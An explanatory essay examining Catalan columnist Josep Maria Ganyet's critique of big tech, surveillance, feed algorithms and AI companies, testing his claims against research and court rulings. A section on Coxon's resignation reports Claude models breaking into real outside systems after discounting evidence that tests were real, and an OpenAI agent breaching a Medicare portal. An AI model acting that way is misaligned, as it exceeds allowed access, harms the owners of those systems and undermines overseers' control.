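# Josep Maria Ganyet on the power of big technology companies and the AI industry

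## Who Josep Maria Ganyet is and what he writes about

Josep Maria Ganyet (born 1965) is a Catalan computer engineer, businessman, lecturer and columnist. He argues that a few American companies hold too much power over people's data, public debate and now artificial intelligence (AI). He criticizes big tech, mainly Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and more recently companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He writes mostly in Catalan for general readers.

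Ganyet has worked in the industry he writes about. He took a computing degree at the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 1988 and specialised in AI, according to The New Barcelona Post's short biography, *Josep Maria Ganyet*. He then worked for IBM and Deutsche Bank on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines and how to make machines usable. In 1994 he founded an internet company, Ars Virtualis. He also worked in online advertising, which he later attacked for its demand for data.

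Today he runs Mortensen, a digital communication company that he co-founded, and teaches audiovisual communication at Pompeu Fabra University. Barcelona Metròpolis, a magazine of the city council, lists his outlets: the television channel TV3, the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, the business site VIA Empresa, and two magazines, *Cavall Fort* (for children) and *Sàpiens* (history). He has also been a regular voice on the radio station RAC 1. An early book of his dealt with human-computer interaction; the two profiles disagree on whether it came out in 1998 or 2000. Barcelona Metròpolis also credits him with a blog in old Catalan, which he wrote in the character of a medieval knight in the United States. (The magazine dates the blog to 1988, before the web existed, so the year is probably a slip.)

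VIA Empresa gives Ganyet the byline "digital ethnographer". He has made his case in one book, in interviews and in many short, ironic columns, but has never developed it into a systematic theory. *Contra l'apocalipsi* (2026), "Against the apocalypse", is typical of the columns. It came out nine days after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and it begins by conceding that we will all die. Two months later, in *Espia? Quina espia?* (2026), "Spy? What spy?", Ganyet remarked that old hardware, buggy software, too much load and one clumsy worker are enough for everything to go to hell, without any superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

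The joke implies that dull failures already do harm and deserve attention now. That is a good argument for fixing old hardware, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence could do worse. As with many of his lines, it is possible to read too much into this one, in this case by taking it as a reply to people who worry about superintelligence.

### The book and its title

Ganyet published *La democràcia mor al núvol* ("Democracy Dies in the Cloud") with La Magrana in 2023. The title reworks "Democracy Dies in Darkness", the slogan *The Washington Post* adopted in 2017. Catalonia Today's *I trust a lot in European values, I trust little in Spain*, an interview about the book, traces the idea back to Watergate and the *Post* reporters who exposed political spying in the 1970s. For Ganyet, the modern counterpart is Catalangate, the spyware operation against people linked to Catalan independence,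 himself included, that the research group Citizen Lab reported in 2022.

Ganyet argues that technology companies record what people do online to predict and influence their behavior for profit, a model the scholar Shoshana Zuboff named surveillance capitalism. Security agencies, he says, then use those records, which give the state a permanent account of citizens' activity that it didn't have to compile itself. He thinks this damages democracy and wants regulation to protect individual rights.

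The records are stored in the cloud. Ganyet told Catalonia Today that the cloud consists of large buildings of concrete, steel and glass that use a lot of energy and have owners, although people picture it as something airy that belongs to nobody. He defines it as "someone else's computer". People who store photographs there copy them to a machine that belongs to Google or Amazon, give up some rights over them, and have to trust the owner to behave.

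The argument depends mostly on the step from companies to states. A company that knows too much about its customers is a nuisance, and it becomes a danger to democracy mainly when someone with political power can get its records or when it gains political power itself. Catalangate illustrates this less well than the title suggests, because the attackers used spyware on individual phones rather than reading what people had stored with Google. A law that fixed one problem would not automatically fix the other.

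### Who holds the power

Asked who drives people apart online, Ganyet named three power groups: Silicon Valley, states and citizens themselves. He said Silicon Valley sets the pace, and gave the example that anyone who wants to campaign against breast cancer can't, because it doesn't suit the companies. He presumably means the nudity filters that have taken down pictures of breasts in health campaigns. If so, "can't" is an exaggeration, because Facebook restored one such post, from Brazil, in 2020 and admitted that removing it was a mistake. But the campaigners still had to wait for a private company to reverse its decision, which supports a weaker version of his point.

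Ganyet says that states use their power to spy on people and to attack or even exterminate dissent, and he gives China and Spain together as examples. Pairing them hides a very large difference in degree.

His inclusion of citizens is more unusual. He says people can wreck democracy with these tools, or manage them well and turn them into "a fantastic, open tool for participation", so his critique doesn't simply divide people into villains and victims. But citizens don't hold power the way companies and governments do. Google or a government can decide something and quickly carry it out, while millions of users have to coordinate first, mostly on platforms that the companies own.

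### What an AI company needs

The AI companies belong with Silicon Valley in this scheme, and Ganyet's question about the cloud (who owns the computer?) applies to them too.

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it enormous amounts of text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the data well. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, and TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, manufactures most of the advanced ones. The chips need a building with power and cooling, so AI companies either build data centres or rent space in them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already the main companies renting out such space before the AI boom.

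An AI company also needs data. Anyone can copy much of the public web (on what terms is a matter for the courts), but a company that runs a search engine, a video site or a social network also has material that its rivals can't get. All this costs a great deal of money, most of it spent before the model earns anything, which favours firms that are already rich or can persuade investors to wait. Finally, the company needs users, who bring revenue and whose requests show where the model fails. A company whose software is already on a billion phones or office computers can offer a new model to all those people at once, while a newcomer has to win users one by one.

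Concentration can arise at any of these points, and a firm may be strong at one and dependent at another. Anthropic builds leading models, but it has taken investment from Amazon and Google and relies on both for computing. OpenAI long depended on Microsoft in a similar way. Anyone who complains that AI is in too few hands therefore needs to specify which part of it they mean. If a company publishes its parameters as an open-weight model, others can run and adapt the model, which reduces the company's control over it, but they still need chips. Ganyet's phrase "someone else's computer" describes the data centres and the data very well, but the chips and the capital less well.

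### AI research and the AI race

In *Contra l'apocalipsi*, Ganyet separates two things that are both called AI. One is the race between companies, an arms race that he calls a child of capitalism and imperialism. The other is a field of research, which he calls multidisciplinary and humanist by definition. He says the race has nothing to do with the research. This distinction lets him attack the companies, and mock the techno-religion he thinks has grown up around them, without rejecting the field he trained in.

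"Nothing to do with" is too strong, though. The researcher whose resignation prompted the column had spent three years on the training of large models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was doing research and taking part in the race at the same time. The field also had military ties before the companies arrived. In the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency paid for much of MIT's AI work. And if the field is humanist "by definition", then no research, however grim its purpose, can count against the claim. A weaker claim would hold up better and would be enough for Ganyet's argument: knowing how to build a system doesn't settle who should own it or how fast anyone should build it, and a person can love the science and object to the ownership.

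*You too can be Randi Williams*, his Barcelona Metròpolis profile of an MIT-trained roboticist who teaches children about AI, makes clearer what he means by "humanist". The profile argues that technology should help people to be human, and that somebody has gone wrong if it doesn't. It also argues that ethics has to run through the whole design of a system, whereas big tech firms often use "ethics washing" to polish their image. The profile doesn't always separate Williams's views from Ganyet's, but he plainly approves of hers. He writes that people without technology are at the mercy of those who wield it, and the remedy he draws from her work is education, so that more people can wield it.

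He consistently treats AI as a tool, and he defended that view in *Nexus* (2025), his review in Barcelona Metròpolis of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book of the same name. Harari describes political systems as information networks. In a democracy, the courts, parliament, the press and universities each process part of the information and correct one another. A totalitarian state sends everything to a single centre, which in the twentieth century could not handle the volume. Harari fears that AI could handle it, and would find more patterns the more data it had, which might make totalitarianism efficient.

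Ganyet replies that Harari gives AI an agency and intent it lacks. He argues that AI depends on goals humans set, and that without something to maximise it is as useful as a computer showing its screensaver. He considers misuse a real risk but not inevitable, because humanity has managed nuclear risks for nearly eight decades and has kept biological weapons out of dangerous hands.

This only partly answers Harari's point. The scenario, as Ganyet retells it, requires only an irresponsible leader with a powerful AI, not an AI with a will of its own. The argument that AI is a tool also leaves out cases where a person sets a goal and the system pursues it in a way the person never intended. He is too generous on biological weapons, since in 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators, killing five people. Still, the premise is useful elsewhere in his thinking, because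 if AI does what its owners direct it to do, it matters a great deal who they are and how many there are.

### AI in his own classroom

Ganyet's use of AI has changed a good deal since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He was finishing the book then, and as an experiment he gave the chatbot the subjects of the last chapters and the conclusions he hoped to reach. He told Catalonia Today that the texts came back flat, without irony or the double meanings he likes, and that fixing them took longer than writing them himself would have.

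Four years later, he prepares his slides and class examples with AI. In *El MIT agafa la IA per les banyes* (2026), "MIT takes AI by the horns", he describes an interactive explainer that shows how a camera works, starting from the camera obscura, and a phone app for learning Hebrew that he made from shabby photocopies of an old course. He uses these to support the claim that AI lets teachers create new kinds of learning experience. They show that one lecturer can now make things that would once have needed a programmer, but he gives no evidence that students learn more from them.

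Ganyet wrote that column in response to a report by a committee of students, faculty and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. University leaders had asked the committee to assess how people on campus use AI, find innovations in teaching and propose a policy. The committee went further and called for a rethink of what an MIT education is for (MIT, 2026). The report's principles include "augmentation not automation", and its sample rules for course outlines range from unrestricted use of AI to a strict ban, with one version that makes AI compulsory. Ganyet calls it the most serious document he has read on what AI does to teaching, partly because of MIT's prestige as the place where John McCarthy, who named the field, created the programming language LISP in 1958 and Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. He also stresses that the harms the committee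 found are serious.

He is just as unwilling to blame AI for everything. In *PISA suspèn, i no és culpa de la IA* ("PISA fails, and it's not AI's fault", 2026), Ganyet argues that the 2025 results of PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, reflect the twenty years before generative AI. Most of those pupils' schooling did come before generative AI, but ChatGPT had been available for more than two years when they sat the test, so it could have had some effect towards the end.

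A week earlier, in *Parlem d'IA a l'aula, però sobretot, parlem* (2026), roughly "Let's talk about AI in the classroom, but above all, let's talk", Ganyet had discussed Bill Gates's proposal to reserve certain work for people, including childcare, education and health, even where machines could do it. He accepts the idea but complains about the wording, because reservations went badly for Native Americans. He then looks for evidence that children need live human speech, starting with a 1995 University of Kansas study in which Hart and Risley recorded 42 families for an hour a month over two and a half years. By the age of four, the child of professionals had heard about 45 million words and the child of a family on welfare about 13 million, and the children who heard more did better on cognitive measures. The totals are extrapolated from those monthly hours, and professional families differ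 from poor ones in many ways besides talk, so the study is weak evidence that the words themselves made the difference.

His second piece of evidence is stronger because it is an experiment. The psychologist Patricia Kuhl found that nine-month-old babies learned the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room, but not from the same material on a DVD or an audio recording. Ganyet calls such recordings canned words. But a talking AI can answer a child, unlike a DVD, so we can't infer from Kuhl's result what a responsive machine would do, least of all with teenagers. Ganyet says nobody knows what would happen if we left children's education to machines, and he offers the studies only as clues.

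## How he thinks the platforms gained power over data and attention

Ganyet explains the platforms' power in four steps. People store their data on computers that companies own. They accept this, and hand over records of what they do online, because the services are excellent. The companies use the records to predict what people will do, and then to influence it. Because a company earns more the longer people stay, its software fills each user's feed (the stream of posts it selects and orders) with material that divides people. His first two claims are mostly right. His main evidence for influence is an experiment that he gets wrong, and research on feeds supports only part of what he says about division.

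### Shared custody

A photograph stored in the cloud is on someone else's computer, and Ganyet told Catalonia Today that the user then has "shared custody" of the data. He added that the metadata, the data about an activity such as who contacted whom and when, doesn't belong to the user.

He also said that the data stops being entirely the user's property, which is less accurate. Under Google's terms, people keep ownership of the files they upload and give the company a licence to host and copy them. But they no longer have sole control of the files, since Google can scan them, close the account or give a copy to a court. The word "custody" describes this well, except that separated parents can argue over the arrangement before a judge, whereas users can only accept Google's terms or leave.

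Users regain some of that power if their own devices encrypt their files and only they have the key, because the company then can't read the data it stores. But it can still see when, from where and how much they upload, so encryption weakens Ganyet's point about photographs more than his point about metadata.

### The bargain

When the interviewer asked whether all this amounted to Orwell's Big Brother, Ganyet answered "not necessarily". He said these computers are expensive to run and the companies have to charge for it somehow. He calls this a tacit agreement, in which users don't look at the conditions and couldn't understand them if they did, but get Google Maps in return. He would use the term Big Brother only for monopolistic policies or the manipulation of public opinion.

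Ganyet says that companies trade, sell and package the data. Data brokers do this, but Google and Facebook mostly sell targeted advertising. An advertiser describes the people it wants to reach, and the company shows them the advertisement without handing over the records. Google has good reason to keep the records to itself, because they are worth more if no rival has them.

The bargain is weakest on consent. A defender of the companies could reply that people understand it well enough: they know roughly that Google records what they do, and more than a billion of them use Maps anyway. That seems a fair reply when the company only uses the records to choose advertisements. It is much less convincing when the company finds a new use for them, which is what bothers Ganyet most. He said he would happily give his data for the common good, as he gives blood, but companies can't promise to use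 it to serve people better and then use it only to benefit themselves. He contrasted Facebook using face recognition to connect people who know each other with Facebook offering the same data for military use. (Facebook had announced the end of its face recognition system for photographs in 2021, so the example was already out of date, but the distinction is a good one.)

### Prediction, influence and the Facebook experiment

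Ganyet says Google realised that people's searches revealed their tastes so well that it could predict their next click. Facebook then realised that it could also influence people. As evidence, he cites a 2014 experiment on 6,400 users, in which one group got positive news and the other got negative news. Afterwards, he says, people in the negative group swore about going back to work on Monday, while the others looked forward to seeing their colleagues.

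The real experiment was much bigger than the one Ganyet describes, and its results were much less dramatic. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported on 689,003 people, about a hundred times Ganyet's figure, over one week in January 2012. Facebook withheld posts by users' friends rather than giving users news. One experiment withheld positive posts and a parallel one withheld negative posts. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word of that kind from a standard list. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the kind being withheld had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Each experiment had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

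| Posts withheld | Positive words, per 10,000 written | Negative words, per 10,000 written | Total words written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 10 fewer | 4 more | 3.3% fewer |
| Negative | 6 more | 7 fewer | 0.3% fewer |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The largest effect on emotional words was 0.02 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who saw fewer positive posts would have used a smaller share of positive words than a random person from the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody could tell two such people apart by reading what they wrote, so Ganyet's Monday example exaggerates the effect.

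It isn't clear that anyone's mood changed, because people may just have matched the tone of the posts they saw. The researchers argue that mimicry can't be the whole explanation, since people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. But a general change of tone would have the same effect.

They also argue that small effects matter on a network this large, since even the smallest one would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a reasonable point about public health. But Ganyet goes from this kind of contagion to Trump's election, the rise of extremism and belief in a flat Earth, and a change of one word in a thousand over a week is far too small to support that.

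Ganyet could have made better use of the dispute over consent, which is excellent evidence for his claim about the bargain, and much better than the word counts are for his claim about influence. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, decided that its rules for research on people didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After complaints, Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern. He defended the decision to publish and noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules. But he wrote that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Hundreds of thousands of people were in a psychological experiment because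 they had agreed to terms that few of them had read.

### Do feeds divide people?

Ganyet says that feeds show people whatever keeps them there longest, rather than what they like most, such as kittens. He says the algorithms have learned that polarising content gets more clicks, because committed partisans click on posts from their own side and also on the other side's, to criticise or mock them. In his account, a company makes more money when it promotes more extreme views.

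He is right that feeds don't simply show people what they would choose. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political tweets it picked. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but may also have shown people more of what they already believed.

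There is also good evidence that hostile posts affect the people who see them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 American users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as support for political violence, and flagged those that showed at least four. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days, and then for a week the extension either moved flagged posts down or added more of them. On a 100-point scale, feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 points among people who saw fewer flagged posts and cooled by 2.5 points among those who saw more. Anger and sadness also changed, but only while people were using the feed. Jeanne Tsai, a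 psychologist on the research team, told Stanford University (2025) that such content can "hijack" people's attention by making them feel bad.

Two points is a small change, although the study equates it with about three years of growing hostility between American parties. The last survey came the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long the change lasted. The engagement results are more awkward for Ganyet. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, and changing the number of hostile posts people saw made no significant difference to how much they used X.

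Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm that X actually used. For about seven weeks in 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement. It had no significant effect on hostility between parties, but it moved opinions to the right. For example, people who switched to it were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching it off didn't move opinions back, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

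This may also help explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner Meta, found no political effects when they replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed. The algorithm might already have influenced users' politics by then. Gauthier and colleagues' result is far better evidence that a platform can influence politics than the experiment Ganyet chose, but the influence they found was a shift to one side, not an increase in polarization.

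The largest test of whether division pays is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings favoured posts that both parties would value, and one added reliable news. Together they reduced polarisation by just 0.03 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, while on X it *rose* by 19 seconds. If extreme content were as profitable as Ganyet thinks, taking some of it away should have cost the platforms more than this. (Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund two of the five rankings, and some of its staff were among the researchers, which is worth knowing when the finding is convenient for platforms.)

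Some evidence supports him. Stray and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which hostile or toxic posts attracted more engagement. In a controlled experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised. The safest conclusion is probably that feeds can make people a little more hostile, and that nobody has shown that platforms make most of their money this way. The field experiments used American participants, most of whom think about politics in terms of two parties, so the results may not apply to Catalonia.

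Outsiders have only recently been able to check any of this without a platform's help. Martin Saveski, who worked on the *Science* study, told Scientific American that until now only the platforms had the power to shape and understand these algorithms. That supports Ganyet's broader complaint about the platforms' power, whatever effects their algorithms turn out to have.

His own view has since changed, perhaps without his noticing. In 2023 he said that people who like kittens *don't* get kittens. In *Una empenteta a TikTok* ("A nudge for TikTok", 2026), he writes that the algorithm finds whatever a user likes, to maximise engagement, whether the user is a musician who likes jazz, a cook who loves cakes or a paedophile. The newer view is better because it explains why one person's feed is full of political rage and another's is full of cakes.

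The column responds to an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita. Its journalists followed TikTok's recommendations for 35 days and found 1,182 posts with child sexual abuse material, which had 48 million views in total. In May, Maldita had also reported 35 accounts belonging to children, some of whom gave their age as nine. TikTok closed one, although it doesn't admit anyone under thirteen. These findings are mainly evidence of poor work by the people TikTok employs to decide what to remove, though the algorithm may recommend posts regardless of what they show. Ganyet thinks that only pressure that affects the company's profits will change the algorithm.

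### Railway land and data

Ganyet's book compares Musk, Bezos, Gates and Zuckerberg with Stanford, Carnegie, Vanderbilt and Rockefeller. According to Catalonia Today's summary, the earlier magnates could build railways wherever they wanted because Native Americans regarded the land as nobody's. They put American democracy at risk and later cleaned up their image through philanthropy. The modern magnates took possession of data on the internet, a common space that at first had no owners.

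The comparison works best for political power. Leland Stanford was president of the Central Pacific Railroad while governor of California, and later became a US senator. Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led a federal cost-cutting effort, so this part of the comparison looks stronger now than in 2023. Public resources also helped build both systems. Congress granted the railways enormous tracts of land, and the US government paid for the early internet.

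The history of the land is wrong, though. Native nations had territories, fought for them and signed treaties about them with the United States. The people who wanted the land found it convenient to treat it as nobody's. The modern list is odd too. Zuckerberg fits, but Gates got rich by selling software licences and Musk mainly through cars and rockets. The list also omits Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

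A deeper problem is that data, unlike land, can be copied. People who lived in a valley lost it when a railway took it, but someone whose search Google records still knows what they searched for and can tell anyone else. Much of the data also didn't exist until somebody used the service. So users lose privacy and control rather than the data itself, and those shut out of Google's records are mostly rival companies. A court can therefore make a company share data with competitors without taking it away, but sharing gives more companies the same personal records.

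### Two monopolies and no sale

Rockefeller is the best match for Google, because the main charge against his company, Standard Oil, was also monopoly. In August 2024 US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

The other case concerns advertising. Websites that sell advertising space use an ad server to choose which advertisement to show, and an ad exchange runs the auction in which advertisers bid for the space. Google owns a leading ad server and a leading ad exchange. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, Judge Leonie Brinkema found on 17 April 2025 that Google had unlawfully monopolised both markets worldwide and unlawfully tied the two products together.

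The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order the sale and also declined to make Google publish the code of its ad server's auction, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026). Google must instead change its conduct. For six years, EconoTimes reports, AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers, so that a website can leave Google's ad server without losing the exchange's bids. The European Commission, however, says that only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

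The Spanish technology commentator Enrique Dans responded to the September decision with a headline about two illegal monopolies and no consequence. He exaggerated, since both judges ordered Google to change how it does business. But Google has not been broken up, unlike Standard Oil, which was split into 34 companies under an order the Supreme Court upheld in 1911.

These rulings are the strongest support for Ganyet's claim that Google has too much power, and they meet his test for talking about a Big Brother, which included monopolistic policies. They offer little evidence on whether Google's data collection harms citizens. The advertising case was about websites, advertisers and rival firms. More competition wouldn't necessarily reduce tracking, because ten companies competing for the same advertisers might each collect as much data as they could.

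### Worse for whom?

Benjamí Villoslada, who writes for VIA Empresa as a "techno-optimist", judges Google by how well it serves people who are looking for something. *Google torna a cercar* ("Google searches again"; Villoslada, 2026) responds to complaints that Google's AI-generated answers are ruining search because people read them and no longer click through to websites. He asks whether the new Google is worse for people looking for information or for people who had learned to make a living from being found.

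Villoslada thinks the old search engine had been poor for years. Many websites competed to work out what the algorithm rewarded and produced millions of texts that seemed to address readers but were meant for Google. Companies could also bid to advertise on searches for a competitor's name, so someone looking for Coca-Cola might end up at Pepsi, and a well-known firm might have to pay to defend its own brand. Villoslada regards this as part of Google's business rather than a mistake.

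This is a useful correction to Ganyet's picture of a common space that a few men took over. Many smaller businesses exploited it too, and a loss for them isn't necessarily a loss for the public. But the newspapers and specialists whose work the AI answers draw on also made their living from being found. If they can no longer afford to publish, people looking for information will eventually be worse off too. And someone who reads one generated answer instead of choosing among ten links depends more on Google, even if the answer is better.

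## His case against the companies and leaders building AI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said they were racing towards a self-improving superintelligence that could arrive the next year and could end with AI taking control by the end of the decade. The thread had 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Ganyet, who responded in *Contra l'apocalipsi*.

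Ganyet thought the claim was too big to rest on impressions in a thread, without any data. He cited the astronomer Carl Sagan's rule that a claim needs evidence that survives sceptical examination, however plausible it sounds and whatever one or two witnesses say. He also noted that Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which is decent evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but not that he was right.

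### The data Coxon didn't give

Coxon made two claims that need different evidence. One, that the companies don't act responsibly, can be checked against what they do now, and some of the data Ganyet wanted was already public when he wrote. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

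In October, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough yet. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review supports Coxon's complaint about responsibility much more than his timetable.

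The timetable is a forecast that no data could prove in advance. But METR also estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This looks like an early, partial version of the self-improvement Coxon described.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help others accelerate. An employee who posted the same material on X would presumably break a confidentiality agreement. So Ganyet is asking one man for data that the company controls. This is odd, because Ganyet's main complaint about technology companies is that they know so much that nobody else can check.

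### A religion with four horsemen

Ganyet explains the apocalyptic talk by arguing that people have turned AI into a *tecnoreligió* (techno-religion), an idea he first tried out in a column at Christmas 2024. In his account, Coxon is one of the religion's minor prophets, and the four horsemen of its apocalypse are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. He thinks Musk has done the most to earn the title.

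Ganyet also describes a schism in the religion between effective altruists, who fear that advanced AI will overtake us and who fund safety research, and effective accelerationists, who celebrate what the altruists fear. He gives the accelerationists a Holy Trinity of the investors Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and David Sacks, and says they treat Altman as a saint. A month later, in *La mala educació* ("Bad education"), Ganyet (2026) adapted the line from *Don Quixote* about running into the Church, so that Sancho and his master run into AI instead.

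This is good satire, and some of it hardly exaggerates, since Thiel gave a series of lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. The philosopher Francesc Torralba similarly calls technologists the new messiahs in Filosofía & co.'s *Francesc Torralba* (2026), while Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, compares with alchemists instead. But the satire is thin as a description of the two movements. Effective altruism began as an attempt to find out which charities do the most good, and much of its money still goes to causes such as malaria nets. The camps also behave much like ordinary political lobbies. Lacort (2026), in *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, adds the rationalists as a third camp and reports that the dispute has moved from internet forums to US congressional elections, backed by tens of millions of dollars.

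The bigger problem is that calling a belief religious doesn't show whether it is true. Climate activism also has prophets, schisms and a predicted catastrophe, but the planet really is warming. Two days after Ganyet's column, VIA Empresa's *La dogma de la IA i els nous profetes* (2026) argued that people should stop wasting time on whether AI will end humanity and ask what kind of society is being built with it. That is a good question, but asking whether AI will end humanity is a waste of time only if we already know it won't.

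Ganyet doesn't seem to know that either. Ganyet (2026), in *Ho ha escrit una IA o una EN?*, published two weeks after the attack on Coxon, calls superintelligence "a hypothesis and a threat" that we may not be able to control. (The column is about a White House order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". He admits that he had Claude read the order before he did.)

### If it's dangerous, why build it?

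His best argument in *Contra l'apocalipsi* is a dilemma for the four horsemen, who are developing AI at full speed while occasionally reminding everyone that it could destroy us. Ganyet asks why they are developing it if there really is a non-negligible chance of that, and why they say so if there isn't.

The companies have an answer to the first question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls the company's position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) states that stopping the technology forever is neither possible nor desirable. In a 2015 email to Musk, later made public through their legal dispute, Altman wrote that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it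 would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

Amodei can consistently warn people about AI and go on building it if he thinks Anthropic's participation makes catastrophe less likely, for example by lowering the chance from 12% to 10% (made-up numbers). This reply works if other companies would develop the same technology about as soon without Anthropic, and if Anthropic really does behave differently from them.

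The industry's history makes both doubtful. Musk and Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015 because they didn't trust Google, which owned DeepMind. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic, partly over safety. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. Each founder could say the race was already on, but starting another company added a competitor. Competition also leads careful companies to weaken their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. He may be right, but then it's less clear what the world gains from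 having a careful company at the frontier.

The second question (why say it, if it isn't true?) implies that the warnings are marketing, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Marketing doesn't easily explain why Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell. Nor does it easily explain warnings from people who profit from silence or gain nothing from speaking, such as Coxon, who believed in the danger, stopped building and gave up shares. Ganyet made fun of him even though he had done what the dilemma requires.

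A third explanation is that the leaders believe in both the danger and the paradise, and think the paradise is worth the gamble. Goldberg (2026), in *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*, a column from the same week, contrasts the magnates' warnings with their faith in the technology. If this is right, the dilemma loses its logical force, but the moral complaint gets stronger, because four men are gambling on behalf of everyone else.

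### Is a chatbot a kind of feed?

Ganyet also claims that the feed that brings us warnings of the apocalypse is the same kind of machine as the AI we are told to fear. He writes that a feed that selects what we see and a model that selects the next word perform "exactly the same operation".

A language model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*sᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*sⱼ*) over all the tokens, where *s* is the score. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A feed takes a user's history and a set of existing posts, scores each post and puts the highest-scoring posts near the top. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, the score was a weighted sum of the probabilities of various reactions.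 A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so a 1% chance of a reply added more to the score than a 10% chance of a like.

Both systems score options given a context, and they can also use the same type of network. The feed code that X released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's model Grok. But a chess program also scores options and picks one. What a system does to people depends mostly on what its owner trains it to score highly. Engineers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further on people's ratings and on whether it completes tasks. A feed learns from what keeps users clicking and watching. Ganyet makes the same point in *La mala educació*, where he compares an algorithm to a recipe. The machine learns the recipe by itself, but the restaurateur sets the goal.

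Another difference matters for Coxon's argument. A feed can only rank posts, but a model connected to other software can write and run programs, which is how Claude got into other people's systems.

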